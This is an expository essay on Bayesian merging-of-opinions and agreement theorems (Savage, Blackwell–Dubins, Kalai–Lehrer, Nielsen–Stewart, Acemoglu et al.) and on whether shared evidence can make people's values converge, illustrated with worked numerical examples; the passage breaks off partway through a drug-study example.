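# Bayesian merging and agreement theorems as models for the convergence of values

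## Beliefs, values and what it means for them to converge

Merging and agreement theorems are mathematical results about when ideal reasoners must end up with the same beliefs. They belong to Bayesian theory, which treats belief as a matter of degree. A person assigns a probability to each possibility and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. The person's probabilities before receiving a given piece of evidence are called the prior, and the revised probabilities are called the posterior.

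David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that people with different priors can each be sure that their forecasts will become almost identical if they watch the same stream of evidence for long enough, provided none of them rules out anything another thinks possible. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who share a prior but have different private information must have the same posterior for an event once their posteriors for it are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* points out that the two results are near mirror images, since Blackwell and Dubins assume different priors and common data, while Aumann assumes a common prior and different data.

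Both results concern beliefs, but people also disagree about what they want. Some philosophers have hoped that people who knew more and reflected longer would come to want the same things. Whether they would is of interest partly because of extrapolated volition, the idea of looking to what people would want under those conditions. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) presents the argument for convergence before criticising it. According to that argument, much apparent moral disagreement is really disagreement about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences for society. If most disputes were like that, shared evidence would settle most of them. Assessing this argument requires a model that separates what people believe from what they want.

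### Savage's rational agent

The standard model comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first edition 1954) builds it from states, consequences and acts. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. Savage's list includes money and health, but also the well-being of others and the will of God, so the model does not assume selfishness. An act assigns a consequence to each state.

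Savage's example is an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The table gives Savage's consequences, with a number added to each to show how much this cook likes it.

| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet (10) | no omelet, five good eggs lost (0) |
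| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, good egg lost (7) | five-egg omelet (8) |

These numbers are utilities. For each act, the cook multiplies the utility of what the act would bring in each state by the probability of that state, and adds up the products:

U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s))

Here f is the act, s ranges over the states, P(s) is the probability of a state, and u(f(s)) is the utility of the act's outcome in that state. The sum U(f) is the act's expected utility, and a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Suppose the cook thinks the egg has a 0.1 chance of being rotten. Breaking it into the bowl then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, compared with 8.8 for the saucer and 7.1 for throwing it away, so a rational cook breaks it into the bowl.

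Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. The axioms, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, include the requirements that the person can rank all acts without cycles and that how much they like an outcome does not depend on the state in which it occurs. Such preferences determine a single probability function and a utility function that is fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Decision Theory*, these probabilities and utilities need not be the person's actual beliefs and desires, and might only describe a pattern in the preferences. The notes nonetheless favour the ordinary reading, on which the formula fits because it tracks what the person believes and wants. Most talk of converging values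 needs that reading too.

Because the zero and unit of a utility scale can be chosen freely, two people can have "the same values" in terms of utility without caring equally intensely about the outcomes. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a case in which two people rank holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff identically, with Cardiff on top, and would accept exactly the same gambles between them. Cardiff may still be a dream come true for one and merely the best of a bad lot for the other, and their utilities would not show the difference. So when two people's utilities converge, they come to agree only on the order of outcomes and the relative size of the gaps between them.

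Savage's axioms require a person's probabilities to be consistent with one another but barely restrict which probabilities the person starts from, and they leave similar freedom over utilities. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, finds it odd that economists accepted that utilities are personal but in practice refused to accept that probabilities are, although Savage's theory derives both separately for each decision maker.

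### Bayes' rule

Probabilities change by Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

The first factor on the right, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, is the likelihood. Suppose the cook puts the sixth egg in a glass of water and it floats, and that 90% of rotten eggs float but only 10% of good eggs do. The probability that the egg is rotten and floats is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the probability that it is good and floats is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The sum is P(E) = 0.18, so the posterior probability that the egg is rotten is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5.

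With that new probability the bowl is worth 5, the saucer 8 and the bin 7.5, so the cook chooses the saucer. The choice has changed without any change to the utilities in the table. Updating by Bayes' rule always leaves utilities unchanged in Savage's model, because the rule acts on P and has no term for u.

Savage was fairly optimistic that evidence can bring different people's P closer together. He wrote that his criteria do not guarantee agreement among honest people who talk freely to each other, and he was content with that. But in certain settings, enough evidence is almost sure to bring any two opinions very close, provided neither is extreme in a technical sense. He added that the opinions need not become identical.

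### Final values, instrumental preferences and three kinds of convergence

The cook's preference for the saucer over the bowl is instrumental because it depends on a belief about what each act will cause, and it lasts only as long as that belief does. Her ranking of the six consequences does not depend on such a belief, since each consequence already includes everything she cares about. "Final values" here means a ranking of fully described outcomes.

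Describing consequences fully enough takes some work. Savage considers a cook who does not know whether one rotten egg will spoil a six-egg omelet, and who therefore cannot say what breaking the egg into the bowl will lead to. He splits the states into four, one for each combination of whether the egg is good or rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. The consequence is then certain in each state. He thought the same method would work in general. If he was right, one can keep moving factual doubts from the consequences into the states until any remaining difference in how two people rank the consequences is a difference in final values.

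Agreement on means can easily pass for agreement on ends. Nearly everyone favours health, wealth and autonomy, but Forethought observes that these are useful for almost any goal. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasant experience makes a life go well, will campaign for better hospitals alongside someone who thinks that a life goes well when people get what they want, though neither thinks health is good in itself. If both could pursue their ideals much further, they would build quite different lives, and the hedonist's might end in a blissful state with hardly any wants.

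A claim that people will converge can be about their beliefs, their choices or their final values, and evidence for one kind of convergence may be weak evidence for another. Choices are the easiest to observe and probably the most misleading. People sometimes conform because they fear the consequences of dissent. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which defended polygamy as a religious practice until the United States government put it under heavy pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against plural marriage. Most Mormons today disapprove of polygamy, so the pressure may eventually have changed their convictions too, but the change in practice alone would not have proved it. People can also vote alike because their differences in beliefs and values happen to offset each other.

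Charles Stevenson drew a related distinction between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude, and held that ethical disputes usually involve both. According to an Oxford University Press textbook guide, he thought that scientific methods can normally settle disagreements in belief and that this may help resolve those in attitude, but that two people who agree completely on the facts may still disagree in attitude. On another account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, moral judgements are themselves beliefs. If Jane thinks eating meat is wrong and Eric denies it, they hold incompatible beliefs, just as they would if they disagreed about the age of the Earth. On that account a theorem about beliefs might apply directly to morality, though it cannot in Savage's model, where the utility function u represents values.

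### Three people and a dam

Ann, Ben and Cem must decide whether to build a dam across a valley. Each values preventing a flood at 10. The dam would drown the valley, a loss of 3 for Ann, 3 for Cem and 12 for Ben, whether or not a flood would have come. Without the dam, each has an expected loss of 10p, where p is the probability they assign to a flood. To maximize expected utility, each person therefore wants to build when 10p exceeds their loss from drowning the valley. Ann and Ben start with p at 0.2, and Cem starts with p at 0.7. Then all three study the same evidence and arrive at 0.6.

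| | Cost of losing the valley | 10p at first | Choice at first | 10p after the evidence | Choice after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 2 | refuse | 6 | build |
| Ben | 12 | 2 | refuse | 6 | refuse |
| Cem | 3 | 7 | build | 6 | build |

Ann and Cem had the same final values all along and disagreed at first only because their forecasts differed. The evidence brought them to agree. The same evidence led Ann and Ben, who had agreed at first, to disagree, although their beliefs matched at the start and match again now. While both thought a flood unlikely, caring about different things didn't affect how they voted. Merging beliefs can therefore remove or create a disagreement about what to do without changing anyone's final values.

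No further evidence about floods will persuade Ben. Even at p = 1, when the flood is certain, preventing it is worth 10 to him and keeping the valley is worth 12. He prefers having both the valley and the flood to having neither, while Ann prefers neither. They rank two fully described outcomes differently, and that difference doesn't depend on any probability. Only the ratio between Ben's two numbers affects his choices, since he would choose the same way if both were halved, to 5 and 6. The numbers therefore don't show that he loves the valley four times as much as Ann does. The ratio is 1.2 for Ben and 0.3 for Ann and Cem, and value convergence in this example would mean those ratios moving closer together.

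The same evidence can push Ann up from 0.2 and Cem down from 0.7 if they are estimating an unknown rate, but not if they are judging a single yes-or-no hypothesis and agree on the likelihoods. In the yes-or-no case, the evidence multiplies both people's odds by the same factor. The floating egg raised the cook's odds that it was rotten from 1:9 to 1:1, a factor of nine, and it would do the same to the odds of anyone else who accepted the same likelihoods. Similarly, evidence strong enough to lift Ann from 0.2 to 0.6 would raise Cem from 0.7 to about 0.93. QuantEcon illustrates the unknown-rate case with a coin. One observer starts out expecting heads 11 per cent of the time and another 89 per cent, and as they watch the same tosses, both estimates approach the coin's true rate of 65 per cent.

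In the dam example, let p be the rate at which valleys of this kind flood. Suppose Ann and Ben start with the opinion of someone who has seen ten such valleys, two of which flooded, and Cem starts with the opinion of someone who has seen ten, seven of which flooded. All three then read the records of 490 more valleys, of which 295 flooded. Ann and Ben now estimate p at 297/500, or 0.594, and Cem estimates it at 302/500, or 0.604. These opinions are similar in Savage's sense, and the remaining gap is too small to change anyone's vote.

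The example assumes that Ben's cost of 12 is final, but real people's stated values often are not. Suppose Ben values the valley itself at 3, as Ann does, but is 90 per cent confident that a rare orchid grows there, whose survival he values at 10. His cost is then 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12, and he votes as before. If a botanical survey found no orchid, his cost would fall to 3 and he would support the dam. An observer would find it hard to tell this Ben from the earlier one, since both oppose the dam however certain the flood becomes. But this Ben's disagreement with Ann is factual and the survey could end it, whereas the earlier Ben would still oppose the dam after reading the survey.

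## Theorems showing that shared evidence merges beliefs

Savage's theory lets a rational person start from almost any prior. Critics objected that such probabilities are too subjective to explain why science is objective. According to Nielsen's *Essays on Learning and Induction* (2019), the standard reply comes from Savage's 1954 result that enough shared evidence is almost sure to bring two opinions close together. Savage proved this for repeated observations of the same kind, such as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias.

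Suppose two people know that a coin lands heads either 60 per cent or 40 per cent of the time. One, the believer, gives odds of 99 to 1 in favour of 60 per cent, and the other, the doubter, gives 99 to 1 against it. Each head multiplies both people's odds on 60 per cent by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If they see 120 heads and 80 tails, both people's odds grow by a factor of 1.5 to the power of 40, or about 11 million. The believer's odds are then about 1.1 billion to 1 and the doubter's are about 110,000 to 1. The believer's odds are still 9,801 times the doubter's, but both people now give the 60 per cent hypothesis a probability above 0.9999, and few decisions could depend on the difference.

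Other Bayesians drew the same conclusion. Patrick Suppes wrote in 1966 that a well-designed experiment will swamp divergent priors. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Savage wrote in 1963 that this merging is one reason people call empirical research "objective". Zaffora Blando quotes both passages in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* as examples of how subjective Bayesians answer their critics.

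Much of the evidence people argue about comes from processes that may change over time and in which earlier events affect later ones, unlike coin tossing. Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that opinions can merge in those cases too.

### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Suppose Paula and Quinn watch the same endless sequence of observations, such as coin tosses. Before it starts, each has a probability for every event that the sequence could settle, including "the tenth toss lands heads" and "more than half of all tosses land heads in the long run". Call Paula's probabilities P and Quinn's Q. Neither has to believe that the observations are independent or that the process stays the same over time.

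The theorem requires Q to be absolutely continuous with respect to P, which means that Quinn gives probability zero to every event to which Paula gives probability zero. Paula then rules out nothing that Quinn thinks possible. In Zaffora Blando's terms, Quinn is at least as dogmatic as Paula. One way for Paula to meet the condition is to give some weight to Quinn's view. If P is one quarter Q and three quarters something else, Paula gives every event at least a quarter of the probability that Quinn gives it.

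Blackwell and Dubins measured the difference between two people's beliefs with total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It runs from 0 to 1. At a distance of 0.1, Paula and Quinn differ by at most ten percentage points on every event, however complicated.

Let dₙ be the total variation distance between Paula's and Quinn's forecasts of the whole remaining sequence after n shared observations. According to the theorem, if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then dₙ goes to zero with Q-probability one, so Quinn is certain that their opinions will merge. If P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, Paula is certain of it too.

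QuantEcon gives a toy example with only five possible sequences, or paths.

| Path | Paula's probability | Quinn's probability | Quinn's divided by Paula's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |

The distance between them is 0.2 at the start. The first shared observation shows whether the true path is one of the first two or one of the last three. If it is one of the first two, Paula gives each a probability of a half while Quinn is sure of path 2, and the distance rises to 0.5. If it is one of the last three, the distance falls to 1/6. Quinn gives these cases probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, so he expects a distance of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1/6, or about 0.23, which is slightly more than at the start. A second observation identifies the path, and they then agree completely, unless it is path 1, which Quinn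 had ruled out. So opinions that are bound to merge eventually need not get steadily closer.

Clark Glymour and John Earman pointed out that theorems qualified by "with Q-probability one" establish only that Bayesians are certain their opinions will merge, not that the opinions will merge. Nielsen accepts this point. He asked when a Bayesian's probabilities must converge on every possible path, and found that the prior probabilities of what the person learns must not become arbitrarily small. Coin tossing violates this condition, because any particular record of a thousand tosses has a very low prior probability.

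In *Convergence of opinions*, Vovk (2023) proves a version of the merging theorem for two forecasters who issue probabilities for the infinite future at every step. Either their forecasts converge in total variation or at least one of the forecasters is discredited. A forecaster is discredited here if someone betting at the forecaster's odds could become infinitely rich without ever risking debt. Two forecasters whose forecasts never converge therefore cannot both keep a good record forever, although both may keep one for a very long time.

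### How the proof works

The proof follows a single number, the likelihood ratio. After n observations, divide the probability that Quinn's prior gave to everything seen so far by the probability that Paula's prior gave to it:

Zₙ = Q(first n observations) / P(first n observations)

Suppose Quinn and Paula are watching a coin, and Quinn gives heads on the first toss a probability of 1/9 while Paula gives it 8/9. The ratio of Quinn's probability for the observed tosses to Paula's begins at 1. It falls to 1/8 if the first toss lands heads and rises to 8 if the toss lands tails. Paula's expected value for the ratio after this toss is 8/9 × 1/8 + 1/9 × 8, which is again 1.

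An observation x multiplies the ratio by Q(x)/P(x), where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities they assign to x given what they have already seen. Averaged using Paula's probabilities, this factor is Σ P(x) × Q(x)/P(x) = Σ Q(x) = 1. So Paula expects the ratio, on average, to stay the same. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. Another example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that never goes below zero converges to a finite limit with probability one. To see why, suppose the martingale kept swinging between values below 1 and values above 2. A gambler could treat it as the price of a share, buying whenever it fell below 1 and selling whenever it rose above 2. The profits from these swings would grow without limit, while the gambler would lose less than 1 on the last share bought, because the price can't fall below zero. A martingale is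 a fair game, so no one can expect to make such profits from it.

The limit, Z∞, is the number in the last column of the table of five paths. Absolute continuity ensures that Quinn's probability for any event equals the sum of Z∞ over the paths in that event, weighted by Paula's probabilities (or an integral, if there are infinitely many paths). For the event that Z∞ is zero, the sum is zero, so Quinn is certain that the ratio will settle at a positive number.

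Once the ratio has almost settled at a positive number, new observations barely change it. The factor Q(x)/P(x) must then be close to 1 for the observations that actually arrive, which suggests that Paula and Quinn now make almost the same forecasts. The rest of the proof establishes this for all future observations jointly.

After n observations, Quinn's probability for a particular continuation is Z∞/Zₙ times Paula's. Total variation distance is half the average amount by which that multiple differs from 1, so

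dₙ = (average of |Z∞ − Zₙ|) / (2 × Zₙ)

where the average uses Paula's posterior. In the five-path example, suppose the first observation leaves paths 3, 4 and 5. The ratio is then 0.8/0.6, or 4/3. It will end at 1, 1 or 2, so it has 1/3, 1/3 or 2/3 still to move, an average of 4/9. Dividing by twice 4/3 gives 1/6, the distance found earlier.

The denominator approaches a positive number, so it remains to show that the numerator goes to zero. Zₙ gets close to Z∞, but the average could stay large if Paula still gave a little probability to continuations in which the ratio would become enormous. This cannot happen if Paula gives Quinn's view a weight of one quarter from the start, because the ratio can then never exceed 4.

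In general, Z∞ may have no such ceiling, so the proof splits it at a number M into the part up to M and any excess above it. The part up to M is bounded, so the average error in estimating it goes to zero. In the limit, the excess adds at most twice the amount by which Z∞ exceeds M on the path that actually occurs. This bound holds for every M, and it is zero when M is larger than Z∞ on that path. The numerator therefore goes to zero, and so does dₙ.

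The proof requires absolute continuity. Suppose Paula gives some event probability zero and Quinn gives it 0.1. As long as she doesn't rule out the observations themselves, her probability will stay at zero after any finite number of them. Quinn's posterior may rise or fall, but he expects it to average 0.1 at every stage. He therefore always expects the distance between their posteriors to average at least 0.1, so he cannot be certain that they will merge. Nielsen gives a short proof of this converse and credits it to 1994 work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer.

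The proof also requires countable additivity, the rule that, for an infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Savage's axioms guarantee the rule only for finite lists. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, give an example in which people satisfy all of Savage's axioms and have compatible opinions, yet disagree persistently. Anyone who uses the theorem to defend Savage's account of rationality must therefore add an assumption to his axioms.

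### Two observers and a coin

QuantEcon works out the coin example in full. Quinn's prior for the coin's bias, meaning its long-run rate of heads, is a distribution called Beta(1,8), and Paula's is Beta(8,1). When predicting, someone with a Beta(a,b) prior reasons as if they had already seen a heads and b tails. After k heads in n tosses, they give the next toss a probability of heads of

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

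Quinn therefore starts at 1/9 (0.11) and Paula at 8/9 (0.89). Their total variation distance is 0.99, which is the difference between the probabilities they give to the coin landing heads more than half the time in the long run (1/256 for Quinn and 255/256 for Paula).

QuantEcon simulated 600 tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.65, and 386 landed heads. Quinn's prediction for the next toss was then 387/609, or about 0.635, and Paula's was 394/609, or about 0.647. These predictions differed by only about one percentage point, but the total variation distance was still 0.23 because Quinn and Paula disagreed more about whether the long-run rate was above 0.641. That value lies halfway between their best estimates, and each of them was uncertain about the rate by roughly two percentage points. Quinn therefore gave the event a probability of about 0.38 and Paula about 0.62 (the difference before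 rounding is 0.23).

The next table shows how fast each kind of disagreement shrinks. The middle column is calculated from the prediction formula, and the last column gives QuantEcon's average over the sequences that a coin with a bias of 0.65 could produce.

| Tosses | Gap in forecasts of the next toss | Average total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.064 | 0.52 |
| 500 | 0.014 | 0.26 |
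| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.06 |

When the number of tosses is already large, multiplying it by ten reduces the gap between forecasts of the next toss to about a tenth, but reduces the total variation distance only to about a third.

After the 600 simulated tosses, the likelihood ratio was about 0.017, so Paula's prior gave the observed record about 59 times the probability that Quinn's did. With more tosses of this coin, the ratio settles near 0.013, or about 76 to 1 in Paula's favour. The evidence still favours her prior over his, even though their predictions now closely agree.

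Strictly speaking, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not cover this simulation. Paula and Quinn each spread their probability smoothly over all possible biases, so each gives probability zero to the long-run rate being exactly 0.65. A coin with a fixed bias of 0.65 will have exactly that rate. The theorem guarantees that opinions merge only with probability one, so it allows exceptions for sequences like this one, which belong to an event that both observers gave probability zero.

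For a coin with a fixed bias between 0 and 1, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that both observers' posteriors approach the same bell curve, and therefore each other. The curve is centred on the observed frequency of heads and narrows as tosses accumulate.

To test a case that the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does cover, QuantEcon drew 80 biases at random from Quinn's prior and simulated 2,000 tosses for each. The average distance was 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. Beliefs merged most slowly for coins with a bias below 0.004, because Paula had thought such coins extremely unlikely and needed a lot of evidence to take them seriously. The theorem doesn't limit how long merging takes, and observers whose priors take more evidence to shift could need far longer.

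### The near future and the whole future

Suppose Tess joins Paula and Quinn and knows that the coin's bias is exactly 0.65. Paula's forecasts for the next toss, the next ten tosses and the next thousand all approach Tess's. But the total variation distance between their beliefs always stays at 1, because Tess is certain that the long-run rate of heads is exactly 0.65 and Paula always gives that event probability zero.

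In 1994 Kalai and Lehrer introduced the term weak merging for when two people's forecasts of any fixed number of future observations converge. Strong merging, as in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, is when their forecasts of the whole future converge. Paula merges strongly with Quinn but only weakly with Tess.

Two people can also merge weakly when neither knows the truth. QuantEcon describes a case that can be pictured as two engineers reading an instrument. Both expect the readings to vary with a standard deviation of 1, but one expects every reading to average zero and the other expects reading number m to average 2/√m. By the ten-thousandth reading, their expectations differ by only 0.02, so their forecasts for the next few readings are almost the same. But the squares of the remaining differences add up to infinity, so an endless run of readings would reveal for certain which of them was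 right. The total variation distance between their beliefs therefore stays at 1. If the second engineer instead expects reading number m to average 2/m, the squares have a finite sum, and the distance falls to 0.08 after 100 readings.

Weak merging is often enough for practical purposes. For example, people deciding whether to build a dam that will last fifty years need to agree about floods during that time, but not about floods in the infinite long run.

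### Players who learn to predict each other

In the cases so far, the observers had no influence on what they observed. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) applies the same idea to players who watch and respond to one another in an infinitely repeated game. Each player knows their own payoffs, which are utilities, and starts with a prior about the strategies the others will follow.

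The strategies that the players actually follow determine the true probability measure over the course of play. Each player also has a subjective measure, determined by the player's own strategy and beliefs about everyone else's. If the true measure is absolutely continuous with respect to a player's subjective measure, then by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem that player's forecasts of future play become accurate. If this holds for every player, their forecasts also merge with one another, since they all approach the true probabilities.

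Each player then chooses the strategy with the highest expected utility, given nearly correct forecasts. Play therefore approaches a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

An example shows what happens to the players' values. Every Saturday, Dana and Eli each go to either the beach or the hills, without consulting each other. Both want company, but Dana prefers the beach and Eli prefers the hills.

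| | Eli goes to the beach | Eli goes to the hills |
|---|---|---|
| Dana goes to the beach | Dana 3, Eli 2 | Dana 0, Eli 0 |
| Dana goes to the hills | Dana 0, Eli 0 | Dana 2, Eli 3 |

Dana thinks there is a 0.7 chance that Eli will go to the beach every week and a 0.3 chance that he will go to the hills every week. On the first Saturday, the beach is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 to her and the hills are worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so she goes to the beach. Eli thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that Dana will start at the beach and then go wherever he went the week before, and a 10 per cent chance that she will always go to the beach. If he cares enough about later weeks, he will spend the first Saturday alone in the hills to draw her there.

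Dana learns that Eli went to the hills and joins him there on the second Saturday. Eli then learns that she is willing to follow him. From then on, each predicts the other perfectly, and neither would gain by going to the beach alone. Dana had given this course of play probability 0.3 and Eli 0.9, so their beliefs were compatible with what happened.

Their utilities have not changed. Dana still prefers that they both go to the beach, and Eli still prefers that they both go to the hills. An observer who saw them walking in the hills every week might wrongly conclude that they had come to like the same things. If Eli had been convinced from the start that Dana would always go to the beach, he would have joined her there, and they would have settled on the other equilibrium with the same tastes.

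Absolute continuity is a stronger assumption here than it is for coin tosses. Dana has to predict someone who is learning about her and adjusting to what she does, and her prior may assign zero probability to the strategy he arrives at.

### Where utility enters

The Blackwell–Dubins proof uses two countably additive probability measures, a shared stream of observations, Bayes' rule and absolute continuity. It combines them into Zₙ, a ratio of probabilities, and dₙ, a difference between probabilities. Neither contains a utility, so the proof would hold whatever tastes Paula and Quinn had, even if they exchanged tastes halfway through. In Kalai and Lehrer's result, the players' utilities help determine what they do, and so what they observe, but learning doesn't change their utilities.

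If people already have the same utility function, their evaluations converge as their beliefs merge. Suppose Paula and Quinn share a utility function, and the utilities of the best and worst outcomes differ by R. If an act's outcome depends only on future observations, the expected utilities they give it can differ by at most R × dₙ, which goes to zero as their opinions merge.

When two people have different utility functions, merging removes only the part of their disagreement that comes from different probabilities. Ann and Ben still disagreed about the dam when their flood forecasts matched. Evidence could change how much each of them values the valley only if that depended on something they could be right or wrong about, such as whether a rare orchid grows there or, more controversially, what is good.

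## Theorems showing when shared evidence leaves beliefs apart

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies to people who rule out nothing the others think possible, are certain of what they have observed, and want to predict further observations of the same kind. When one of these conditions fails, two people can follow Bayes' rule perfectly, study the same evidence forever and still disagree.

### Bets that both sides are sure to win

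Suppose Paula is certain that a coin is fair and Quinn is certain that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time. No number of tosses will change either opinion. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, turn this kind of disagreement into a series of bets. On each toss, Paula pays Quinn $9 if the coin lands heads, and Quinn pays Paula $11 if it lands tails. Paula expects to gain $1 per toss (0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9), and so does Quinn (0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11).

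Over many tosses, average winnings settle at their expected value. Paula is therefore certain that she will win an average of a dollar per toss in the long run, and Quinn is certain that Paula will lose an average of a dollar per toss. Each gives probability zero to an event that the other thinks certain, so absolute continuity fails.

Miller and Sanchirico use such bets to give another proof of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. Suppose Quinn thinks his forecasts and Paula's might differ forever by at least some fixed amount. Each time they differ, they can make a bet that both expect to win, wait for the result and then bet again. The stakes stay within limits because the disagreement never shrinks below the fixed amount. Quinn therefore thinks he might win forever, while Paula thinks this is impossible. If Paula rules out nothing that Quinn thinks possible, they cannot disagree about this,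 so their forecasts must merge.

The proof also shows that absolute continuity requires Paula and Quinn to agree in advance about the long-run result of every possible betting scheme. Miller and Sanchirico find this implausible, because a prior over an endless sequence amounts to a list of forecasts, one for every possible record so far. A person might forecast heads with probability 0.3 after one record and 0.9 after a slightly longer one. Bayes' rule allows any such list, so if two people fill in their lists separately, their later forecasts need not resemble each other.

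*Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997) proves that if one draws two people's priors over sequences of zeros and ones at random, on a very undemanding definition of "at random", the probability that the priors have any chance of merging is zero. This holds even for weak merging, which concerns only the near future.

Paula could guarantee absolute continuity by giving some weight to Quinn's prior, and she could do the same for every prior on a list, even an infinite one. But no list can include every possible prior. Miller and Sanchirico object that she would need to know a lot about the right answer before seeing the first observation.

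### Consensus or complete polarization

Absolute continuity can also hold in part. Suppose Quinn spreads his probability smoothly over all possible biases of a coin. Rosa gives a probability of 0.3 to the coin being exactly fair, and otherwise shares Quinn's opinion. Quinn gives exact fairness probability zero. Rosa's prior is then a mixture:

P = δ × Pₐ + (1 − δ) × Pₛ

Here Pₐ is absolutely continuous with respect to Quinn's prior, while Pₛ gives probability one to an event that Quinn gives probability zero. In this case δ is 0.7. Any prior splits this way relative to any other.

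In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart prove what they call the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law. Rosa must give probability 1 to one of two things happening: either her beliefs and Quinn's merge, or the total variation distance between them rises to 1, its maximum. She must give probability zero to any other outcome, such as the distance settling at 0.6 or swinging back and forth forever. The law assumes that the shared evidence eventually settles every question at issue, and that Quinn gives positive probability to every finite record that Rosa thinks possible.

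We can see why it holds by imagining that a lottery decides which part of Rosa's prior is correct. If Pₐ is correct, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies and their beliefs merge. If Pₛ is correct, Rosa becomes ever more confident of something Quinn will always give probability zero. Quinn is certain that their beliefs will merge, because Rosa rules out nothing that he thinks possible.

Complete polarization in this sense can be fairly harmless. If the coin is fair, Rosa and Quinn will still end up agreeing about the next toss, as Tess and Paula did, and will disagree only about whether the long-run rate is exactly one half. Paula and Quinn's disagreement in the betting example was more serious because it affected their forecasts of every toss.

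Nielsen and Stewart do not think that rational people must satisfy absolute continuity. When there are infinitely many possible sequences of tosses, every prior assigns probability zero to some of them, and no single prior can serve as the standard for all the others. The condition is also a poor measure of how much two people disagree. It fails if one person gives an event probability zero and the other gives it one in a million, but it can hold if they give it 0.01 and 0.99. The philosopher John Earman suggested that agreeing about what has probability zero may be part of what makes a group a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this would make it true by definition that scientists satisfy the condition, and would leave open how often real researchers satisfy it.

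### Doubt about what the evidence means

People who satisfy absolute continuity can still disagree about something they cannot observe directly. Suppose Ines thinks the probability that a drug works is 0.2, and Omar thinks it is 0.8. They read the same endless series of studies, each reporting a success or a failure, but they do not know how reliable the studies are. If they knew that a working drug succeeds in 60 per cent of studies and a useless one in 40 per cent, they would soon agree, like the believer and the doubter watching the coin.

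Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, work out what happens in such cases. Let f(p) be the probability density that a person gives to a long-run success rate of p if the drug works, and let g(p) be the density if it does not. (A density says how thickly someone spreads their probability around a value.) After k successes in n studies, the probability of the record if the drug works is proportional to

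∫ pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ f(p) dp

If the drug is useless, g replaces f and the rest stays the same. As studies accumulate, the factor pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ becomes concentrated in an ever narrower band around the observed success rate, r. In the limit, only the values of f and g at r matter, and dividing one integral by the other gives

limiting odds = prior odds × f(r) / g(r)

If the studies' reliability were known, the number multiplying the prior odds would grow without limit, but here it settles at a fixed value. Suppose 60 per cent of the studies report success, and Ines and Omar both think that rate is four times as likely if the drug works as if it does not.

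| | Prior probability | Prior odds | Odds after infinite data | Probability after infinite data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.2 | 1:4 | 1:1 | 0.50 |
| Omar | 0.8 | 4:1 | 16:1 | 0.94 |

Omar's odds are still 16 times Ines's, as they were at the start. More studies would only establish more precisely that the success rate is 60 per cent, which they already know. Both now give the next study a 0.6 probability of reporting success, so their forecasts of the evidence have merged, as the Blackwell–Dubins theorem requires. But they still disagree about whether the drug works, which is what a patient deciding whether to take it wants to know.

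Acemoglu and colleagues show that even a small doubt about the studies can cause a large disagreement. Suppose that Ines's prior is now 1/3 and Omar's is 2/3. Ines is 99 per cent sure that the studies give the right answer between 69.5 and 70.5 per cent of the time, while Omar is 99 per cent sure that the figure is between 71.5 and 72.5 per cent. Each gives the remaining 1 per cent to the possibility that the studies are uninformative, with every success rate equally likely whether or not the drug works.

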